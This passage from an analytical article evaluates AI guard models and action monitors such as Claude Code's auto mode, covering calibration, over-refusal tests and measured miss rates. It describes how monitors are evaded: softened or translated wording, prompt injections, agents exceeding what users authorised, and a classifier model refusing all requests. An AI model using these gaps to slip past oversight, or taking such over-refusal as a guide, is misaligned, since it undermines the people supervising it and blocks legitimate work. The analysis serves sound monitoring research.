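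A score can also look better than it is when the labels come from the same source. Some of the confidence scores in the study measure how many of a model's sampled queries return the same result on a given set of databases. In all 16 combinations of score and model, the score looked better when the labels came from the databases used to compute it. A similar problem could arise if the same language model both scores an agent's actions and labels the calibration sample.

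The fix is to have people label a random sample of both passed and blocked cases without seeing the scores or the original labels. The operator can then report the risk under each set of labels.

### Searching for a threshold

Many developers try a range of thresholds on labelled data and keep the most permissive one whose observed error rate is within the limit. This favours thresholds that did well by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compared this naive rule with three others that use an upper confidence bound on the error rate.

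In simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5 percent limit on errors among accepted cases, the naive rule exceeded the limit in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on how common errors were. The certified rules never exceeded it, but they accepted far fewer cases. When a tenth of all cases were errors, the naive rule accepted 84.7 percent of cases and the best certified rules accepted 0.8 percent.

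Much of that is due to the search over thresholds. The certified rules allow a 10 percent chance of failure in total and divide it among 200 candidate thresholds, so even a perfect detector would need 73 accepted calibration cases to certify a 10 percent error limit. The fixed-order search from *Learn then Test* would need only 22, if the first threshold accepts that many.

Zhou and Wang then tested the rules on real data from faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images. With random splits, the naive rule exceeded its limit in 20 to 68 percent of trials on sounds and 34 to 52 percent on images, while the certified rules did so in at most 2 percent. The detectors in these tests are much simpler than guard models, but the bias from searching doesn't depend on the type of detector.

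A confidence bound doesn't protect against groups missing from the calibration data. In another simulation, certified rules calibrated on three groups and tested on three others exceeded their limits in 9 to 30 percent of trials. In the image data, the failures came from a few image generators whose pictures were hard to detect. Setting a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one cut one rule's failure rate from 27 to 1 percent, but it also cut the share of cases the rule accepted from 62 to 2 percent.

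### What nobody learns from a block

Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm, because it never runs. Harm from passed actions may come to light later, so ordinary operation provides labels only on the passing side of the threshold.

Recalibrating on those labels alone can set the threshold far too low, because they leave out the harmful actions the monitor already catches. Monitor A catches 180 harmful actions and passes 20. If the operator used only those 20 as a new calibration sample for a 5 percent miss rate, the conformal rule would set the threshold at their lowest score, 0.00125, and A would block everything.

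The simplest fix is to have people review a random sample of blocked actions. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would find about 18 harmful actions for A (95 percent confidence interval roughly 11 to 27 percent) and 6 for B (roughly 2 to 13 percent). Users' complaints are no substitute, because people are more likely to contest blocks of harmless actions.

To estimate the miss rate, the operator also has to review passed actions, and a random sample of 1,000 actions that A passed would contain only about two harmful ones. The operator can sample blocked and passed actions at different rates if it weights the results to correct for the difference. If reviewers check one in ten blocked actions and one in fifty passed actions, each reviewed blocked action counts as ten and each reviewed passed action as fifty.

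In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) describe a system that continuously checks a model by labelling a random sample of recent cases and computing an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system stops acting alone and may retrain the model or return to an older version. The bound is valid because every recent case has the same chance of selection. They tested the system on image classification and simulated data. For a vetoing monitor, the sample would have to include blocked actions.

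Other methods learn from partial feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system that either answers a question or says it doesn't know, and users rate only the answers. If the system answers, the rating also applies to every more permissive threshold, because each would have allowed the same answer. If it abstains, it learns only that it would also have abstained at any stricter threshold.

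The method draws its threshold at random, favouring thresholds that have worked well. Its average error rate can exceed the target, but the excess shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of questions. This holds even if an adversary chooses each question after studying the system's past behaviour, as long as the adversary can't predict the current random draw. But a vetoing monitor that used this method would sometimes apply a permissive threshold in order to learn. That may be acceptable for spam, though for database deletions a human audit is a better way to learn.

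*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) quantifies some of the effect of missing labels. Its system combines many predictors and abstains when those favoring abstention hold more than a share ρ of the total weight. Without labels for the cases on which it abstains, the bound on wrong abstentions grows by a factor of 1/ρ and the bound on wrong predictions by 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.1, these factors are 10 and 1.11, so a system that abstains readily still limits wrong predictions well but gets little information about whether it abstains too much.

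### The unfamiliar-input test

Unfamiliar input breaks exchangeability, but it helps distinguish a cautious monitor from an overconfident one. A monitor whose scores reflect its uncertainty gives more middling scores to unfamiliar actions and, if its blocking threshold is low, blocks more of them. An overconfident monitor keeps giving scores near 0 or 1.

Suppose monitors A and B review 1,000 actions that use a tool missing from their training data, and 20 of the actions are harmful. A scores 600 of the 1,000 actions at 0.10 and the other 400 at 0.01. B scores 100 at 0.97 and the other 900 at 0.001.

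| Monitor | Familiar actions blocked | Unfamiliar actions blocked | Unfamiliar harmful actions passed | Number implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 2 | 4 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 17 | 0.9 |

A tester can run the same comparison on a real monitor:

1. Choose a tool, language or type of harm that is absent from the monitor's training and calibration data.
2. Collect unfamiliar and familiar actions with the same share of harmful cases, and have people label them without seeing the scores.
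3. Run the monitor at its usual threshold, and compare the scores, block rates and miss rates of the two groups.
4. Apply the signed test to the unfamiliar actions that pass.

If the familiar and unfamiliar groups don't have the same share of harmful cases, a higher block rate on the unfamiliar group might only mean that it was more dangerous. A good monitor also doesn't have to block more unfamiliar actions, because one that generalises well can recognise the harmful ones and pass the rest. The evidence against a monitor is low scores on unfamiliar actions that turn out to be harmful.

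No published study runs this whole test on a vetoing monitor, but several run something close to parts of it. *Safety Reconstructed* counts how often guard models are wrong with more than 90 percent confidence on benchmarks held out from training. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful text well but made many more of these confident errors than the paper's own guard. The count combines misses and false blocks, so it is evidence of overconfidence but not specifically of a lack of caution.

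*ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from lists of harms and asked models whether unsafe content belonged to a remaining category or to none. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign content that fit none of the remaining categories to one of them anyway. This suggests that they are poor at detecting new kinds of harm. It doesn't show that they would have let the content through, because all the content in the test was unsafe.

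Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, imitated an update of the underlying language model by adding noise to the numerical representations that simple toxicity classifiers take as input. The classifiers' AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is chance, but their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72 percent of their errors. The paper describes the noise as a shift of about 1 degree, but its formula for random noise gives about 31 degrees in 896 dimensions, so a real update might do less damage.

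Li's network-traffic classifiers behaved differently. Each was calibrated to produce a set of labels that would usually include the right one. On traffic from another dataset, the sets never included it, even where the classifier's single best guess was right 78 percent of the time. Between 96 and 100 percent of the sets were empty because no label was probable enough to qualify. An operator can see that sets are empty without knowing the right labels. A system that escalated every empty set would have stopped almost everything, while one that acted on the best guess would have continued as usual.

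## Does the monitor block uncertain cases or alarming words?

Two versions of the same guard model can block ordinary prompts equally often but for different reasons. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared Qwen3Guard with a copy that had extra training on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary prompts. Karne set each version's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The original then flagged 0.4 percent of harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, while the copy flagged 13.7 percent. Such words appeared only in harmful requests in the extra training data, so the copy learned to block the words themselves.

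A tester can find differences like this by changing one feature of a case at a time and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

The best-known test set of this kind is XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes it as 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that it pairs safe prompts containing a sensitive word ("kill a process") with unsafe counterparts. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a successor, XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marks the words in each that might cause a refusal. A tester can replace a marked word and see whether the monitor's verdict changes.

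*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports a similar test on eight chat models, which refuse requests themselves instead of vetoing another system. In harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, swapping one influential word for a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while swapping an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 points. But in nearly all the refusals of harmless prompts with an added word, the model treated that word as part of the request. Replacing a word is therefore a cleaner test than adding one, since a careful reader might also wonder what someone wants if they ask for a recipe and then write "bomb".

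Over-refusal tests often report results only for safe prompts, which favours monitors that rarely block. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives precision and recall for several guards on XSTest. These figures imply that Llama Guard 3 blocks about 3 percent of the safe prompts and misses 20 percent of the unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 4 blocks about 7 percent and misses 22.5 percent. Both guards miss unsafe prompts at a much higher rate than they block safe ones, so caution doesn't explain their wrong blocks here.

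### The same harm in softer words

A monitor can do well on XSTest and still depend on wording. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same intent, from indirect to blunt. Each guard in this table had a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Indirect harmful requests flagged | Blunt harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
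| WildGuard | 0.0% | 54% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | 40% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.6% | 15% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 4.0% | 59% | 76% |

These four guards rarely block a harmless prompt just because it contains an alarming word, but they often fail to block a harmful one that isn't bluntly worded. Wording affects gpt-oss-safeguard the least, but it has the worst XSTest score, so ranking the guards by over-refusal alone would put it last.

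Two language models and two human annotators confirmed that the intent stayed the same across versions, though the annotators did not always agree on which of the two more direct versions was blunter. An indirect request may still be more ambiguous and deserve a lower score, but Karne also tested the effect of bluntness by changing Qwen3Guard's internal activations without changing the text. Adding half the average activation difference between blunt and indirect versions raised the share of indirect requests it flagged from 26 to 91 percent. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, while a difference computed only from harmless prompts raised the share to 70 percent. This is strong evidence that Qwen3Guard's verdict depends partly on bluntness itself, though Karne ran the experiment on only one guard.

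Guards that screen instructions to robots show the same pattern. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that guards flagged 92 to 98 percent of bluntly harmful instructions and no harmless ones. Most guards flagged 0 to 2 percent of instructions that only implied the harm, although annotators recognised the intent in 82 percent of cases. A monitor that blocked when in doubt would stop many of these instructions.

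Developers can train a monitor on contrast pairs, but the result depends on which pairs they choose. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of pairing a request to make a bomb with one to make a cake. This teaches the model that "make" is harmless but doesn't stop it from relying on "bomb". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instead keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary and changes only the intent. Its smaller model has a false-block rate of 4.3 percent and a miss rate of 9.5 percent across seven benchmarks, which don't include XSTest.

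Training a monitor on more safe prompts that look harmful can make it miss more harmful requests. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the copy's training data, the share of safe XSTest prompts it flagged fell from 13.7 to 9.6 percent. But its catch rate on harmful indirect requests that the protected chat model would answer also fell, from 42 to 3.5 percent, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Training on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness raised the catch rate to 89 percent, and the copy flagged 9.4 percent of the safe XSTest prompts.

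### Parallax and the wrong kind of text

The classifier in *Parallax* makes a similar mistake with agent actions. It was 98.8 percent accurate on held-out text from its own prompt-injection dataset. But when it checked all types of action, the system wrongly blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks, each with a confidence of 1.00.

When the classifier flags a possible injection with a confidence below 0.85, a language model gives a second opinion. None of the 14 actions got one, because the classifier's output showed no uncertainty about them. These blocks are therefore evidence of miscalibration, and a higher threshold wouldn't have prevented them.

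By default, the system skips the classifier for seven types of action and sends them straight to the language model. This setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions, while the stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks. Blocking 36 percent of the remaining actions at random would have caught all three extra attacks only about 5 percent of the time. The classifier may therefore help, but three attacks are too few to be sure. The classifier may also have caught harmful deletions just because they were deletions. Giving it matched pairs of harmful and harmless deletions would show whether it did.

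### Cases that divide careful people

False blocks look more like caution if they fall mainly on cases that careful reviewers disagree about. Suppose ten reviewers judge each of the 9,800 harmless actions in the running example. Each action is called harmless by a majority, but for 1,000 of the actions at least three reviewers disagree.

| Monitor | Disputed actions blocked | Undisputed actions blocked |
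|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 220 of 8,800 (2.5%) |
| B | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) | 844 of 8,800 (9.6%) |

Most of monitor A's false blocks are on actions that some reviewers would also have stopped. Monitor B blocks disputed and undisputed actions at the same rate, so its false blocks are unrelated to the reviewers' doubts.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable data for such a test. It has ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, chosen to include many that divide people. Ordinary benchmarks usually have one label per item, and that label may be wrong. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several annotators judged prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset and agreed with the original label for 72.5 percent of them. For another 15.2 percent, the original label was "safe" but the annotators said "harmful". If a guard blocked those prompts, the original labels would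 make these false blocks, even though most people would support them.

Disagreement about a case doesn't always mean the case is uncertain. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by mistakes in following the task, unclear policies and differences in values. If annotators disagree because some judged the prompt when they should have judged the answer, blocking the item isn't a sign of caution. A tester should therefore ask reviewers for their reasons.

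Training can also remove the information a monitor needs to express this kind of doubt. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, a majority label records it only as hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that this makes models overconfident where people disagree, but its evidence comes from one boundary in one hate-speech dataset.

### Guards with a middle label

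Qwen3Guard labels items as safe, unsafe or controversial. Operators block controversial items in strict mode and allow them in loose mode. The developers trained strict and lenient models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and labeled items controversial when the models disagreed. These may or may not be the items that people disagree about. Comparing the labels with ratings like those of Li and colleagues would show how far the two kinds of disagreement overlap.

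The best mode depends on the benchmark. The largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 percent on Aegis in strict mode and 76.0 percent in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode is better, with 82.8 percent against 68.9. The published average of 90.0 percent for prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, while either mode alone averages about 86. *OpenGuardrails* also objects that an operator must accept or reject all controversial items together, which its own adjustable threshold avoids.

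How strict a guard appears can also depend on the benchmark. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards and finds that the ShieldGemma models block far too much harmless content. But in Hu's tests, ShieldGemma 9B rarely flagged harmless items and missed half of the harmful ones. The difference could come from the content, the definition of harm or the settings, so neither result alone shows that ShieldGemma is cautious or lax.

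### When the action cannot be undone

A cautious monitor should block a larger share of uncertain actions when those actions are irreversible. If permanent damage made a miss 199 times as bad as a false block, instead of 19 times, the right threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and monitor A should also block the 1,000 actions it scores at 0.01.

One test uses an action that the user may or may not want, such as deleting an old folder. The tester presents it to the monitor with and without a backup, and describes each version in both plain and alarming words ("permanently purge"). A monitor that responds to the stakes will block more often when there is no backup, whatever the wording, while one that responds to alarming words will block more often when the description includes "purge", even if the folder is easy to restore.

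A system can fail this test even if its harm scores are accurate, because its operator may use one threshold for everything. It may also fail because it lacks information. The language model in *Parallax* receives only the type and content of an action, which usually don't show whether a backup exists.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran the closest published test. They kept users' instructions the same but changed the computer environment so that an obvious shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks to clear their YouTube history, and the modified browser also contains other history that the agent should keep. The best guardrail judged every action from the ordinary tasks correctly, but no guardrail had an F1 above 0.48, averaged over the three possible labels, on 58 actions from the modified tasks. Adding the best guardrail to an agent reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15 out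 of 45 tasks, and also stopped one task that the agent had previously completed safely.

These guardrails often failed to detect that the consequences had changed, which counts against calling them cautious. But the change made a harmless shortcut harmful, so the test doesn't show how they respond when the stakes rise and their uncertainty stays the same.

### Rewording and repeated runs

If a small change in spacing reverses a verdict, the monitor was either close to its threshold or unreliable. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 proposed agent actions, 352 of them unsafe. They changed only the user's request, first altering its spacing, then rewording it six ways in English and translating it into other languages.

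| Guard | Harmless actions blocked | Unsafe actions caught | Verdicts changed by spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | 98.8% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.9% | 97.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | 100% | 1.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.3% | 99.7% | 6.1% |

Gemma 4 12B and GLM 5.2 have almost the same error rates, but GLM changed its verdict six times as often. The hosting service may explain some of the difference, because the researchers ran Gemma themselves and used GLM through a cloud provider. gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7 percent of its verdicts, which is about what we would see if it decided a quarter of the cases by coin toss and always gave the same verdict on the rest.

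Verdicts that change between runs on the same command are compatible with caution if the scores are middling and the system blocks whenever any of several runs returns "unsafe". They are evidence of miscalibration if the scores jump from near 0 to near 1. The four legitimate commands that the language model in *Parallax* blocked may be examples of changed verdicts, because they take the same path through the system in both settings, yet the default run passed all four.

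Stable verdicts aren't necessarily cautious either. Gemma 4 12B is very consistent and wrongly blocks almost a third of harmless actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request. Rewording the request therefore wouldn't change its verdicts, but the guard also wasn't using the request to decide whether a doubtful action was what the user wanted.

Rewording the request in English changed general-purpose models' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than changing its spacing did. For ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, the difference was 3.5 points. Translation had larger effects. When the request was in Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5 points more of the harmless actions and caught at least as many unsafe ones, which might be caution about an unfamiliar language or just a tendency to block foreign text. The smaller Nemotron Nano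 9B caught 7.4 points fewer unsafe actions, the opposite of what a cautious monitor should do. For a request to recommend a hotel in Paris, the guard TS-Guard blocked 12 percent of the agent's steps in English and 92 percent in Turkish.

### Telling the monitor to err on the side of blocking

Developers sometimes tell a monitor to block when in doubt, as Anthropic does in the first stage of auto mode. The instruction might lower the threshold, which moves the monitor along its ROC curve, or it might add blocks at random. Developers can find out which by running the monitor on the same labelled actions with and without the instruction and counting the harmful actions among the new blocks.

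Suppose the instruction makes monitor A block 2,000 actions instead of 1,000. If the instruction works like a lower threshold, the extra blocks catch 10 of the 20 harmful actions that A missed, while random extra blocks would catch about two. For monitor B, a lower threshold would catch 20 more harmful actions and random blocks about 16, so the instruction could do little better than chance.

The tests by Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest that such instructions mostly act like a lower threshold. Their average values of d′ and c imply that telling models to refuse when unsure raised the catch rate from about 75 to 80 percent and the false-block rate from about 4.6 to 5.8 percent. Adding random refusals until the false-block rate rose by the same amount would have raised the catch rate to only about 75.3 percent. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, that the effect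 of safety reminders on over-refusal varies widely across models and datasets. Both studies tested models that refuse requests themselves, so a developer should repeat the comparison on the actual monitor.

Even a real change of threshold can add blocks for bad reasons. When Karne lowered Qwen3Guard's threshold until it flagged 5 percent of ordinary prompts instead of 1 percent, it caught 62 percent of the indirect requests that the protected model would answer, up from 24 percent. Random extra blocks would have raised that to only 27 percent. But it also flagged 8 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, up from 0.4 percent. It was now more likely to block these than ordinary prompts.

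The tester should also look for actions that the monitor blocked before the instruction but passes after it. Lowering the blocking threshold can't make the monitor pass an action it used to block, so these reversals come either from random variation or from a change in how the monitor ranks actions. If they are more common than reversals between two runs with the same prompt, the instruction has probably changed the ranking.

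## What did tests of a deployed veto monitor find?

Current versions of Claude Code start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic calls the mode's classifier "deliberately conservative". The company and several outside teams have tested it, and the share of dangerous actions it stopped ranged from 19 to 94 percent across tests, largely because the tests used very different actions.

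### A quick filter and a slower second stage

Some actions run without review. The classifier checks the rest in up to two stages. In stage 1, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning first, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it passes the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reads the same input again in stage 2, reasons in text and gives a final verdict.

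The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent nor text planted in a file can bias the classifier toward approval. A version given only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for stage 1 alone and for the full pipeline. The values of d′ and c in this table follow from the first two columns.

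| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

The false-block rates come from 10,000 real tool calls in Anthropic employees' sessions. The overeager actions are 52 real cases in which the agent did more than its user had authorised, and the data leaks are 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere.

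Stage 1 performs much like the invented monitor A. Stage 2 can overturn Stage 1's blocks but can't catch dangerous actions that Stage 1 missed. It improves discrimination, but it also raises the criterion (c) from about 0 to 0.85, close to monitor B's 0.9. The full pipeline is therefore "conservative" in the signal-detection sense of being reluctant to block, the opposite of what Anthropic means by the word. That reluctance can be reasonable when danger is rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the two bell curves fit the data, the pipeline acts like a monitor that blocks when the probability of danger is above about 2 percent, a lower threshold than A's.

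The 17 percent is 9 of the 52 actions, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. The sample is selective, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. The sample supports the claim that auto mode misses a noticeable share of real overeager actions, but 52 cases would be too few to establish a 1 percent miss rate even if the classifier had caught them all.

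The 10,000 calls give a fairly precise estimate of how often auto mode would interrupt Anthropic's staff, but they are weaker evidence that every block was a mistake. If ten of the calls were dangerous, the pipeline would block about eight of them, so about a fifth of the roughly 40 blocks counted as false positives would be correct.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses count against the claim that the classifier is cautious, because it accepted weak evidence of consent despite its rule about the agent's own choices.

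### The price of the second stage

Anthropic could have let stage 1 decide alone. That would lower the miss rate by 0.17 − 0.066 = 0.104 and raise the false-block rate by 0.085 − 0.004 = 0.081. With π for the base rate, and with each error weighted by its cost, stage 1 alone is better only if

C_miss / C_block > (0.081 / 0.104) × (1 − π) / π ≈ 0.78 × (1 − π) / π

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using stage 1 alone would prevent about one more miss per 10,000 actions and add about 810 false blocks. It would break even if a miss were about 780 times as bad as a false block. That ratio falls to about 77 if one action in 100 is dangerous, and rises to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is.

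If each false block takes up one minute of a person's time, 780 of them take up 13 hours, and the second stage is worth having unless a typical miss does more harm than losing those hours. Many false blocks take less than a minute, because the agent receives the reason and tries another route. But they also count toward Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks in a session. At the published rates, stage 1 alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, and the full pipeline after about 5,000.

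The break-even ratio is uncertain because the difference in misses comes from only about five of the 52 actions. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the ratio would be about 1,600 if stage 2 really added 5 percentage points to the miss rate, and about 400 if it added 20. For the synthetic data leaks, where stage 2 added 3.9 points, the ratio is about 2,100. A leak of company secrets may well be that many times worse than a wrongly blocked action. Anthropic has since put such leaks in a category that auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks.

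### Requests that leave the scope open

An independent evaluation appeared in April 2026. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the request leaves open which objects the agent may touch, how far any damage could spread or how risky the work is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0 percent of the harmful ones got through (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). Some of the actions never reached the classifier. The published rates imply these counts for the 160 that did:

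| | Blocked | Passed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27 | 64 | 29.7% |
| Permissible | 22 | 47 | 31.9% |

Of all 160 actions, 57 percent were harmful, compared with 55 percent of the blocked ones, so on this workload a block carried almost no information about whether an action was harmful. The sample is too small to rule out some ability to distinguish harmful actions from permissible ones, since the true block rate could plausibly be up to 12 points higher for harmful actions.

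Ji and colleagues stress that their workload is fundamentally different from Anthropic's, so their 81 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. Their tasks are ambiguous by design, so they can't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but they do test what it does when authorisation is unclear. A cautious monitor should block the most in those cases. If more than half of the actions are harmful and the harmful ones can't be distinguished from the rest, a monitor that treats a miss as at least as bad as a false block should block every action. Auto mode blocked 31 percent, though it had no way to determine how many were harmful.

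A language model supplied the labels in the April study, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November they ran the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and labelled each action by checking its targets against the benchmark's list of permitted targets. Auto mode missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. None of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

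Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions labeled out of scope broke only rules that nobody had told the monitor. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. The researchers added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's monitor judge the same actions again.

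| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Falsely blocked, original request | Falsely blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the rules helped the monitors tell which actions to block, rather than just making them block more. Missing information therefore explains the poor results better than bad judgment does. But missing information doesn't support the claim that the monitors were cautious, because a cautious monitor would block or ask when the scope was unclear.

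Claude Code's verdicts also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, all with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16, so its verdict changed on at least six of them. The classifier probably had low confidence in its verdicts on those actions but still allowed them in some runs.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer all 197 stage 2 requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. An operator who saw only the missed actions might have thought the new model was more careful, even though stage 2 had stopped working.

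### Harm that the command doesn't show

A monitor may also lack information about what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results apply more to the design than to the product Anthropic ships.

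| Monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna reading the full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with the command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The same model was lax in auto mode and very strict when it read the full dialogue under the researchers' instructions. The two set-ups also differ in the agent program and in what the model sees, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. The last row shows Caper, a system proposed by Wu and colleagues that first runs the command in a sandbox, shows the model which files changed, and undoes the changes if the model blocks the command. Better information reduced both errors, as it did with the missing rules.

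### Auto mode against human reviewers

People who approve actions by hand make mistakes too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

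Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Both stopped another 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

This is strong evidence that people who click through many prompts miss obvious dangers. It is much weaker evidence that auto mode is cautious, because Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the experiment. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. If the 1,053 prompts contained only a few different commands, the effective sample is much smaller for auto mode than for people.

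Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their mode, so the manual sessions may have involved more chances to do serious damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends doing so for high-stakes changes.

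An analysis at Gusto found that about 10 percent of sessions included a denial, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure counts all denials, whether or not the blocked actions were dangerous. With a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one false block, so the Gusto figure could arise even if no action were dangerous.

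### Tests with deliberate attacks

The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, and withheld others. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Unless the new misses were random variation between runs, they suggest that the classifier's ranking of actions changed as well as its threshold.

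The results on the held-back attacks are evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic saw, but they don't show whether false blocks also increased. Anthropic warns against taking 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This shows little about how well auto mode's monitor works, because even without a monitor, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. In the same test, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03 to 5.83 percent with Codex's Auto-review on, so Auto-review or the other restrictions in that mode stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would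 have worked.

### Other action monitors

OpenAI's own figures for Auto-review are better. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9 percent, because users approve almost everything. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues also found that someone could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving a command.

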